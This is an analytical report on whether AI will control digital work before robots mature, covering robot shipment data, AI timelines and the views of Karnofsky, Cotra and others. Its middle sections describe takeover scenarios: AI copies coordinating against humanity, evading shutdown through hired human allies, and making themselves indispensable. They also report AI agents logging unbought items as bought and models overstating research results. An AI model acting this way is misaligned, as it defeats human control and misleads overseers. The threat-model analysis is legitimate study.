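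*AI 2027* cites the Second World War as a precedent, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. This is good evidence that factories can change products quickly when governments insist, but the planes and tanks already worked, while the robots in the scenario are new designs that superintelligences have yet to produce. Kokotajlo also points to data centres, because the computing power companies use to train AI has grown about threefold a year without a wartime effort. Current sales of humanoid robots are weaker support. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* (2026) notes that production is growing fast from tiny numbers and that most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, although it still counts the trend as some evidence.

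The scenario also depends on governments and workers cooperating. Lee hoped that people would not put up with taking orders from AI through an earpiece, but *AI 2027* assumes they will if the pay is good enough. The governments in the story waive their rules because each fears the other's weapons. Binder argues more generally that if one country's regulations keep the robots out, another country will accept them and become much richer.

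Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since revised their dates for AI itself. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, they explained that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. In July 2026, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published the same month, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless governments step in. The group has not published a comparable revision of the lag between superintelligence and robots. Several of its posts from December 2025 to October 2026 update its AI timelines, but none has a title about robots.

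*AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, that the United States and China agree to pause AI at about the level of top human experts, postponing superintelligence until 2040. Physical growth continues during the pause. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, GDP grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, after which countries cap growth at one doubling a year, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Robots would then have taken over most physical work years before superintelligence arrived, because the treaty had delayed it. *AI 2040* puts the chance of such a deal at 5 to 20%.

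## The view that controlling digital work is enough without robots

Lee and Kokotajlo disagree by decades about when robots will take over physical work, but both think the date matters a lot. On a third view it matters much less, because billions of people can already do physical work and most working people take instructions for money. An AI that controlled enough computers, bank accounts and organisations could get people to do physical work long before anyone built a good robot.

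### A population with no bodies

Holden Karnofsky made an early version of this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He wanted to show that AI could overpower people without being much cleverer than they are. He supposed that around 2036 a company would train the first system able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The number of copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

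Karnofsky thinks we should worry about highly skilled AIs even if they can act only over the internet, because we should worry about a similar number of equally skilled people trying to bring down civilisation that way from another planet. The AIs could recruit human allies, operate machines remotely and make money from research or trading.

Karnofsky agrees that switching off the servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects them to find computers that are safe from shutdown, for example by having human allies rent property and servers for them. He also expects companies to have spread AI through the whole economy by then, because it is profitable.

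Karnofsky assumes that the AIs work together against people, and leaves the question of why they would for other essays. Without that assumption, their numbers matter much less, because hundreds of millions of copies working for rival companies are not a single army. His AIs also eventually build robots and military equipment, so they do without bodies only at first.

Later versions rely less on numbers. The 2026 essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that a small but cognitively superior system could prevail by capturing a few levers of power, without controlling most physical resources. One of its examples is Portugal, a small and fairly poor kingdom that forced much larger states overseas to grant it trading monopolies in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. This is good evidence that a few people can dominate many, but not that an AI without bodies could, because the Portuguese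 owed much of their success to better ships and cannon.

In another version of this view, AI doesn't have to capture anything. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might build AI so deeply into infrastructure that they become unwilling or unable to shut it down. An AI could encourage this by making itself indispensable to those who would make that decision.

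### How AI could direct human workers

All these versions need people to do physical work, at least at first. To direct these workers closely, an AI would have to see what is happening on site, tell each worker what to do, coordinate many workers and pay them. Small experiments have now tested each of these steps, though some went badly.

An AI agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, for the company Andon Labs. Luna sees the shop through security cameras and has a company credit card, a phone number and email, according to blooloop. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave it $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna writes that it asks staff or "the Board" when it needs something physical done. This is much looser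 guidance than the real-time advice Davidson and Hadshar imagine AI giving each worker.

Workers also have to correct the instructions. Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs. It ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which the baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame".

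Coordination seems to be the hardest step. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 journalists sent requests to an Andon Labs purchasing agent. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the deadline. A large building site involves far more than a hundred tasks at once, and Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, said the agent is really good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred.

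Paying people is easier, but so far AI agents have done it through companies that people own. Andon Labs is the legal employer of Luna's two full-time workers and guarantees their wages. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. Through a software interface, AI agents can search the site for people, assign them tasks and pay them in stablecoins, a digital currency. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that one agent helping to run a convention noticed that supplies were low and paid a person to deliver beer.

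RentAHuman seems to have attracted many more willing workers than AI employers. By March it had hundreds of thousands of workers, according to Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. A reporter who tried it "didn't make a single cent", according to the full title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings from the end of May, nearly all of them from RentAHuman. Almost half asked for physical action, and 37% asked for a photo as proof, a simple way for a remote client to check the work. But only 72 listings had a label naming an agent or bot as the client, and these came from 20 account names.

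The rush to sign up still gives some reason to doubt Lee's hope that people would refuse to take orders from AI, since hundreds of thousands were at least curious enough to register within weeks. But registering for odd jobs is a much smaller step than wearing an earpiece all day, and workers who can quit at any time give up very little.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) claims that an AI agent that hires people gains all the physical abilities that people have. But the people it hires may not obey it. Baristas who know enough to stop an egg order would also notice if they were helping with something sinister, as Lee expects the staff of a killer-robot factory to do. Lee's objection is weaker if the AI wants power stations, chip plants and data centres, because people already build those for money and would see nothing odd in the request.

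### The tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar estimate a tenfold gain from AI direction, which Forethought expects could happen "within a few years". The figure is the rounded product of a factor of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organisations and 2 for additional manual workers.

The figure for more productive workers comes from studies of mostly manual jobs. In one, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times as much as the average worker. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly one in 740, would produce 1.6 times as much. A similar study gives 1.9. Forethought uses 2, partly because AI might make people more productive than today's best workers.

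In the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's note, David Manheim objected that a few workers may be far better than a bell curve allows, in which case 2 is too low. Benjamin Todd replied that studies normally find a bell curve, except in some elite knowledge work. The figure of 2 may also be too high, because the best bricklayers are fast partly due to stamina and practised hands, which an earpiece can't supply. If instruction only brought average workers up to one standard deviation above the mean, the gain would be 1.2.

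For organisations, Davidson and Hadshar use studies in which firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as average. They stop at two standard deviations because AI without advanced robots can't quickly improve a firm's equipment. The best firms probably also hire the best workers, so multiplying the gains from better workers and better organisations counts some of the gain twice. Steel mills and chemical plants already run around the clock, so better planning can add less there. A clothing factory that tripled its output would need almost three times as much cloth.

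Doubling the number of manual workers looks hardest to justify for the world as a whole. Another reader of Forethought's note pointed out that manual workers far outnumber office workers globally. Many people who lost office jobs might also prefer unemployment benefits to working on a building site. If one office worker switched for every three existing manual workers, the manual workforce would grow by a factor of 1.33.

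Multiplying the factors of 1.2 for workers, 1.7 for firms and 1.33 for numbers, output would rise about 2.7-fold. That is much less than tenfold, but an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 34 years to grow 2.7-fold.

The size of the boom matters less for control. An AI whose only goal was to keep its data centres running would need the existing technicians to keep turning up, but they would not need to work any faster. Close direction by AI might also make those technicians easier to replace. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that wages could become more equal because people following AI's instructions would be more interchangeable. Much of the Taiwanese chip workers' power comes from knowing things that nobody else knows, and they would lose that power if an AI could talk a newcomer through the job.

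### Losing control and being wiped out

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. But if they killed everyone before they were self-sufficient, they would be "taking themselves down with us". The lag of physical automation therefore protects people much better against extinction than against losing control.

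A forum post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, reaches a similar conclusion. An AI could rule without robots by enslaving people, but to rule a world without people it would need robotic infrastructure that ran without human labor. The post also notes that an AI could destroy itself along with everyone else. The lag therefore protects people only if the AI wants to survive and correctly judges what it needs to do so.

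In a post on X quoted by Amadori and colleagues, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple wrote that timelines to human extinction remained "long", at 10 to 20 years, while timelines to an "irrecoverable loss-of-control event" now seemed "short", at 1 to 5 years. On these figures, people could live for 5 to 19 years under systems they could no longer control. The causes he had in mind, economic competition and "psychological parasitism" (presumably AI that exploits people's attachment to it), do not require robots.

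Others see extinction as a nearer danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team working to keep AI under human control, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). This is compatible with Dalrymple's dates, since someone whose best guess is 15 years can still see a 10% chance of it happening within ten. But anyone who thinks early extinction is likely has to explain how AI could keep running without human workers so soon, or why it would not care whether it did.

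Surviving a loss of control to AI might not be worth much if it only delays extinction. As the Existential Risk Observatory said in reply to Vermeer, an AI already in control could take its time building robots. The people it ruled would then be building their own replacements. They could refuse or cut the power, but they might then lose their wages, food deliveries and hospitals. Whether that threat would keep them working depends on whether they need the AI more than it needs them.

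### Handing over decisions

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They warn, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that if society's systems drift away from human interests, people could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

Suppose an insurer lets AI settle small claims, and later all claims, because it is faster and cheaper than staff. A rival that keeps human reviewers takes a week over each claim and loses customers, so it switches to AI too. Ten years later, neither company employs anyone who has ever settled a claim. Each step was easy to reverse at the time, but reversing all of them would now take years of hiring and training, and whichever company went first would lose business to the other.

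States face similar pressure. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the US Senate that people might lose control of AI "by gradually handing it over" as organisations came to rely on it for decisions. Armies have an especially strong incentive to hand decisions to AI, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

This version avoids the most doubtful assumption in Karnofsky's argument, because the AIs don't have to be hostile, work together or even disobey. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that competition could produce a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly loyal. He regards liberal democracy as a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily.

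If Duvenaud is right, a long lag in robotics would preserve only part of what made citizens valuable. States would still need people to drive lorries and repair substations, but they would need far fewer clerks, engineers and officials. Rulers have often depended on the labour of serfs and slaves without giving them a say.

The slowness of the process is also a reason for hope, because voters and regulators could notice it and insist that institutions keep people who can do the work. The Monday-morning test shows how deeply an institution has integrated AI, but a more useful measure of control is how long the institution would take to return to working without it. A tax office that could do so within a month has kept a kind of control that one needing ten years has lost. The gradual argument is strongest if most institutions become dependent on AI at the same time, because then people have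 no alternative institution to switch to.

### Skipping robots altogether

Others share Cotra's view that a superintelligence might skip large robots and design microscopic machines or new organisms that copy themselves and build what it needs. One reader of Forethought's note suspected that this would take "1 lab and a few days", which would make most of the analysis of robot factories irrelevant. Another suggested growing large "biorobots" out of small organisms, since fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days.

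*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* explains the appeal of molecular technology in these scenarios. Ordinary robot factories take time to build, and people would see them and could attack them. Molecular technology might be quick, hard to detect and able to run without people. But many people think superintelligence and nanotechnology are each unlikely, and the combination even more so. The post gives this as one reason why they are sceptical about AI risk.

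Fruit flies show that complex things can multiply quickly, but that does not mean anyone could design an organism that builds power stations. Designing one would require experiments, which need laboratories, supplies and time. Forethought expects that some technologies might not speed up until the industrial explosion has begun, because researchers would lack the physical infrastructure to test them. It also allows for the opposite order, in which AI develops nanotechnology early, which speeds up physical growth.

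Suppose developing a new organism takes 200 rounds of testing, and each round takes a week because cells have to grow. If each round depends on the results of the one before, the work takes almost four years, however fast the AI thinks. If better theory cuts the work to ten rounds, it takes ten weeks. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many rounds a superintelligence would need. During the testing, the AI would depend on laboratory staff and their suppliers, unless it already had robots that could do their work.

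## How wide the gap is in late 2026

The three views share the assumption that robots are behind AI that works on computers. How far behind they are depends on whether one compares what the machines can do or how much people have come to rely on them.

### Software and other office work

AI's best results in 2026 go well beyond what most office jobs require. One is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and another is in medical diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compares an AI system with generalist physicians on simulated cases, which they worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. Because the cases were simulated, this is evidence of capability but little evidence of how much hospitals depend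 on AI.

Software companies have been quick to put new AI capabilities to use. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The code-hosting company GitHub used AI agents to rebuild the program that runs its coding agent, a job of more than 800,000 lines of code. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by the newsletter Engineer's Codex, the work took about three and a half months and cost about $120,000 in AI fees. One engineer led most of it, with support from a team, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

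AI is so deeply integrated at such a company that if it stopped on Monday, programmers could still write code, but by Friday they would have written far less than planned. The longer-term problem might be worse, because somebody would have to maintain 800,000 lines that no person had written.

Customers also spend a great deal on AI. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026). But spending is a poor measure of dependence, because a person who pays for a chatbot might easily cancel it, while a firm that spends very little on AI might be unable to send invoices without it.

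Even AI companies can't yet automate all of their own research. In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

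This is only one research problem, so it can't show how good AI is at research in general, but it fits Cotra's expectation that agents doing AI research on their own would get stuck. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, which is a problem for integration in particular because a laboratory that can't trust the write-ups has to keep researchers who can check them.

### Where the humanoids went

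Estimates of how many humanoid robots manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 30,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives both figures. The lower one is a worldwide count by the firm Smart Analytics Global, and the higher one is a Chinese industry alliance's claim for Chinese vendors alone. Two other market-research firms, Counterpoint Research and IDC, estimate just over 22,000 and nearly 25,000 respectively. The counts may differ partly because the sources define "humanoid" differently, since some of the models have two arms but roll on wheels.

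Humanoid robot shipments by all accounts grew several-fold in a year, but estimates of what the robots are used for conflict. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) summarises IDC figures in which about 69% went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centres. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) describes the last of these as data-collection centres, so those robots are presumably helping to train other robots. *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) reports that more than 60% went to entertainment, research and data production, whereas *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (TechNode, 2026) puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%.

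| Estimate | Shipped, first half of 2026 | Share in practical use | Robots this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | 13% manufacturing, 5% warehousing and logistics | about 4,000 |
| IDC, from Sellers | nearly 25,000 | about 30% "real-world work" | about 7,500 |
| TechNode | about 19,100 | over 70% industrial and commercial | over 13,000 |

A robot that a shopping centre rents to dance for customers would probably count as "commercial" in the highest estimate and "entertainment" in the lowest. Counterpoint Research puts another 19% in service and guidance, such as helping visitors or working in pharmacies. Adding that share would bring its total close to IDC's.

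A robot bought for a factory may not do useful work there. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 and that the number working was in the low thousands. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports this estimate and one by Helen Fang of the bank HSBC that factories account for about half of Chinese demand for humanoids. The two estimates may be compatible if many of the factory robots are still on trial.

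However, a growing share of humanoid robots is going into practical use. By IDC's figures, about 16% of 18,500 humanoids, or roughly 3,000, went into real-world work in 2025. More than twice that many followed in the first half of 2026.

Shipments then sped up again. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the total to over 38,000 by the end of September, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Shops, amusement parks and public transport drove the growth. The Chinese company Agibot may have close to 1,000 robots in one chain of amusement parks by the end of the year. A project that puts robots in pharmacies has moved from a pilot to regular operation, but most factory and warehouse projects are still experimental.

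Humanoid makers seem to lack customers more than production capacity. *China can build humanoids at scale* (Chan, 2026) reports that robot makers in China told the Associated Press they had thousands of orders, but some experts thought demand lagged behind the capacity to build humanoids. Agibot's head of supply chain, Zhan Kun, also thinks the main bottleneck is finding uses that make commercial sense, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026).

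Agibot expected in July to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots during 2026. According to Counterpoint Research, it had shipped about 14,300 by the end of September. To reach even 40,000, it would have to ship more robots in the last three months of the year than IDC counted for the whole industry in six months.

Humanoid makers' revenue is still small. Worldwide, they took in a little over $740 million in the first half of 2026, an average of about $370 million a quarter. OpenAI alone took in 27 times that average in its third quarter.

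The average humanoid now costs just under $30,000, about the price Binder assumed. But the average includes many small models that people buy for shows and research. A robot built to carry loads in a warehouse can cost several times as much.

### What the working robots do

Most humanoids with real jobs repeat one task in one controlled area. BMW used robots from the American company Figure AI at its South Carolina plant for 11 months. Sellers reports that they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts and helped make more than 30,000 cars, or about three parts per car. The robots showed that they could do the task, but BMW did not depend on them, since the plant kept making cars after Figure retired them.

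Agility Robotics, another American company, has perhaps the longest commercial record. Its humanoid Digit carries plastic crates called totes and has been in commercial use for nearly three years. At the car-parts maker Schaeffler, Digit moved about 25,000 totes with roughly 98% accuracy, by the company's figures. If the other 2% were mishandled totes, someone had to correct about 500 of them.

Agility reports that Digit has worked more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). That is a respectable test of a new machine but very little labour, about what 11 full-time employees would do in three years if each worked about 2,000 hours a year.

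Agility published its accounts because it was about to go public. In 2025 it had net sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $174,362 and sold no robots, according to Nexithon Technologies. That revenue is about a third of the $500,000 fee Agility charges an employer to test Digit on site. Agility plans to charge $8,500 a month for its next model, and renting out three or four of them for six months would bring in about the same amount.

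Revenue this small can rise or fall sharply with a single contract, and some customers may be waiting for the new model. Agility has more than $300 million in orders for it, but GeekWire reported that these come from a three-year contract for 1,000 robots with one undisclosed customer and depend on Agility reaching certain milestones. Agility has built only about ten of the new model so far.

The logistics company GXO has used Agility's humanoid robot Digit in a Georgia warehouse since 2024 and will add it to two more warehouses in early 2027. This expansion is better evidence of the robot's usefulness than a trial would be, but GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. Agility's slides list only three robots at GXO.

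Chinese factories may be moving faster. In June, eight Agibot robots worked around the clock for six days on a line that makes tablet computers. According to Agibot, they loaded and unloaded parts to within a millimetre and sorted good products from bad without a mistake. The company needed about four months to get the first workstation running but only one to two weeks for each later one.

The drop in set-up time may matter more than the accuracy. If it holds elsewhere, a factory with a hundred identical workstations could automate them all soon after the first, but one with a hundred different tasks would save much less time because each task might need its own four months. Industry executives quoted in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) think the machines still struggle with tasks that require intuition or departing from programmed routines.

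### Five million older robots

Machines already do a lot of physical work, but humanoids do little of it. Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, or over 30 for every humanoid shipped.

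Worldwide, there are 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66 employees. South Korea has 1,066, or about one for every nine, as the federation reports in its *Press Releases* (2026). Some industries already depend heavily on physical automation. If these robots stopped, many car factories would have no finished body frames by the next day.

Most physical automation involves little AI. A fixed, pre-programmed arm works very well when the same part arrives in the same position thousands of times a day, but badly for repairing a pump or wiring an old house, where each job differs from the last. Automation lags in this flexible physical work, which makes up a large part of mining, construction, maintenance and transport.

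The older robots make the gap harder to measure in another way. Better AI could make them easier to program, and the federation thinks AI is already opening automation to new tasks and customers. An AI expanding production could use the 38,000 humanoids and also millions of these older machines, which are stronger and more precise, though it could not use a welding arm to repair a power line.

Some machines fall between the fixed arm and the humanoid because they move around but do one kind of job. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, of which 117,000 were for transport and logistics. In October 2026 the Japanese retailer Aeon opened a logistics hub with more than 90 robots that are three to four times as productive as humans, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. The hub cut 39 workers, but Aeon's total workforce grew by more than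 11,000 in the same year.

Driverless taxis are the best example of flexible physical work that machines already do commercially, because they have to handle constantly changing street conditions. Waymo has thousands of cars on the road and is a much more established business than any humanoid robot maker. It is still not deeply integrated into American transport, since most of its passengers would find another way to travel if the service stopped tomorrow.

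### What forecasters expect

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

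These dates are surprisingly late compared with Cotra's date of early 2030 for parity in AI research. The difference is partly because the panel's milestone covers *every* non-physical occupation, so a single profession that is hard to automate could delay it by years after AI had overtaken people in most of them. The panel also answered several months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and some members might have given earlier dates after seeing it.

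Most robot forecasts end around 2030. In April, IDC predicted on its website that annual humanoid shipments would pass 510,000 by 2030. By October it had raised the figure to 750,000. An increase of almost half in about six months suggests that neither number is very reliable.

Elon Musk is more optimistic. Tesla began building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in late 2026, and Musk told investors that the company would need at least a year to reach 20,000 a week, or about a million a year. If Tesla reached that rate in 2028, it would be making more humanoids than IDC expects the whole industry to make in 2030.

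The research firm Gartner expects much less adoption by customers, predicting that through 2028 fewer than 20 companies will put humanoids into production use in manufacturing or supply chains, mostly in tightly controlled settings. For older types of industrial robot, the International Federation of Robotics forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of only about 7% a year.

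Even if IDC's higher forecast proved correct, people would still do most factory work in 2030. If shipments grew by the same percentage each year, from 50,000 in 2026 to 750,000 in 2030, manufacturers would ship about 1.5 million humanoids over those five years. The federation's figures imply roughly 330 million manufacturing employees. Even if every humanoid worked in a factory and none wore out, there would be about one for every 220 employees.

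If superhuman AI arrives by about 2030, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect unless governments step in, it will almost certainly come before AI is deeply integrated in physical production. It is less certain to come before deep integration in offices. Software firms already depend on AI, but the diagnosis study shows how far a system can outperform professionals before anyone relies on it. In 2030, AI could be deeply integrated in offices but not in physical production, or there could be a superhuman system that most institutions have barely begun to use.

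If the panel's dates are right, physical production could instead come to depend on AI before AI outperforms the best experts across most cognitive work. Robots would have about 20 years to improve after 2030, and even Lee thinks 10 to 20 years would be enough to go from a good prototype to 100 million cheap humanoids. The order of these two milestones therefore depends at least as much on when superhuman AI arrives as on how many robots are built by 2030.

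## What holds robots back and whether better AI removes it

Cotra thinks humanoid robots do little useful work mainly because the software that controls them is poor, whereas Lee also blames their hardware. If the software is the main problem, an AI that outperformed human engineers could quickly make existing robots far more useful. If the main problem is fingers that can't feel and motors that wear out, better software would help much less, and people would keep their physical jobs for longer.

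### Why some skills resist automation

Moravec thought that a skill is hard to copy if it has been evolving for a long time. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Ege Erdil (2024), who wrote for the research group Epoch AI, adds that the skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. He points out that basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Being good at communication gives an animal little advantage if the rest of its species is bad at it, so natural selection did little to improve the skill. Seeing, walking and grasping meet both conditions.

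Erdil also argues that evolution can't have stored the finished settings for catching a ball in our genes, because the genome is too small. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, and recording the strength of each in a single byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome holds only about 400 megabytes by his figure, or 250,000 times less, and people share much of that with plants. Genes can specify the brain's general layout, some instincts and a way of learning, and each child then learns to catch from experience.

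If this is right, engineers need to match the brain's way of learning, but they don't have to reproduce a billion years of animal experience. Erdil estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, roughly as many as one high-end AI chip, and a total of 10²³ to 10²⁵ by the age of 30. The leading AI systems already use at least that much computation, and much more data. Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms, at least for the skills that evolution optimized most. This mildly supports Cotra's view, because AI could discover a better algorithm. But evolution also improved eyes and hands, which an algorithm can't supply.

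Erdil thinks that strong selection also leaves little variation between people, which is why the oldest skills look easy. For example, almost everyone walks well, but very few people can do research mathematics. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the bigger the gap between typical people and the best with the same training, the sooner AI will automate the task. One reader objected that hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast. Another replied that an ordinary 30-year-old could walk a marathon in about nine hours, 4.5 times as long as the fastest runners take, whereas 4.5 times as much thinking time would not help an ordinary person beat a chess champion.

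In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would automate mathematical and scientific reasoning, software engineering, novels, music and digital art, and parts of management before it automated the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Most developments since fit this order. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, while nobody has automated plumbing. AI's record in research is patchier, as Epoch AI's test showed. In management, AI agents can hire staff and order stock but still need people to correct them.

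This was a fairly easy test, because in 2024 AI was already good at coding and no robot could fix a sink. Driving fits the theory less well. It demands good eyesight and quick reactions, but Waymo was selling driverless rides years before AI proved a famous conjecture. Driving may be an exception because a car has only a few controls and needs to avoid objects, not handle them.

### Whether the paradox predicts anything

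The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would involve rating how hard each task in a broad sample is for people and for AI, then plotting one rating against the other. Researchers instead pick the examples that interest them.

Programmers constantly automate tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as measuring how bright a picture is, and nobody writes about them. Tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs, attract little serious research because there is almost no progress to report. That leaves tasks that are easy only for people, such as playing football, or only for AI, such as searching the web. If 1,000 tasks were divided equally among these four groups, a task's difficulty for people would not predict its difficulty for AI. But if researchers ignored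 the first two groups, the remaining 500 tasks would show a perfect inverse relationship.

This is a serious objection to the paradox as a general law. It is a weaker objection to the claim that physical automation currently lags, because that claim is about work employers pay people to do, whether or not researchers find it interesting. But if the paradox is not a law, it gives no reason to expect the lag to last.

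Computer vision shows that a lag can end suddenly. Recognising objects in photographs was once a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines. Around 2012, deep learning quickly made AI much better at it. According to Narayanan, researchers had worked out most of the ideas by the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but did not start using graphics chips for AI until much later. He therefore thinks it is "false comfort" to assume that robotics will improve slowly.

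This counts against Lee, who infers the future pace of robotics largely from its past pace. But Narayanan also thinks new technology takes a long time to spread, even after a breakthrough. Waymo began testing its cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. On his view, robots could suddenly become capable and still take decades to become deeply integrated.

Narayanan is less convincing when he calls superhuman AI reasoning a "myth". He argues that reasoning programs have done well in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are fixed, but that open-ended reasoning also needs common sense. In law, for instance, an AI can't write millions of arguments and find out immediately which ones are good. He thinks AI can't quickly become superhuman in medicine because it is limited by what doctors have already discovered.

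The 2026 results are hard to reconcile with this. The rules of proof are fixed, but no set procedure leads to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In medicine, Microsoft's system easily outperformed physicians who had reference materials, so it was evidently possible to reason much better from existing medical knowledge.

But all these problems had answers that somebody could check. A computer can verify a proof line by line, and each medical case had a known diagnosis. Epoch AI's research test was more open-ended, and the models did badly on it and overstated their results. So Narayanan's explanation, that AI does badly where it can't get quick and accurate feedback, has held up better than his conclusion.

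The explanation may also apply to robots, though the slowness of each attempt limits them more than the difficulty of checking the result. Anyone can see whether a towel is properly folded, but a robot needs a minute or so to fold one, and someone then has to crumple it again before the next attempt. A computer can check a great many short proofs in that time.

### A hundred thousand years of data

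Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the shortage of robot training data in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). He calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model on text and images. Training a robot requires video matched with the commands that moved its motors, and the largest such dataset reported by August 2025 contained about one year of it. Goldberg wrote that at that rate of collection, robots would catch up in 100,000 years.

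The rate has since risen. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), published 11 months later, reports training on more than 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, of real-world robot movements. The gap has therefore shrunk from 100,000-fold to about 9,000-fold. If the largest dataset grew tenfold every year, it would reach 100,000 years of data in about four years. That would be very expensive, because people produce most of this data by controlling robots from a distance (teleoperation) and have to repeat each task many times.

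Goldberg doubts that the cheaper sources, simulation and online video, will be good enough. Simulations can teach robots to walk, fly and do backflips, but they can't reliably teach them to handle objects, because friction and tiny deformations are very hard to model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry, but software can't recover precise finger movements from flat images.

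Goldberg would prefer to put specialised robots to work and save the data they record. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. If those 22 years are operating time, each machine sorted about 500 packages an hour. Goldberg says the machines drop a package a few times an hour, which makes them more than 99% reliable. But sorting packages teaches a robot little about wiring a house, so this method has to spread gradually from each skill to similar ones.

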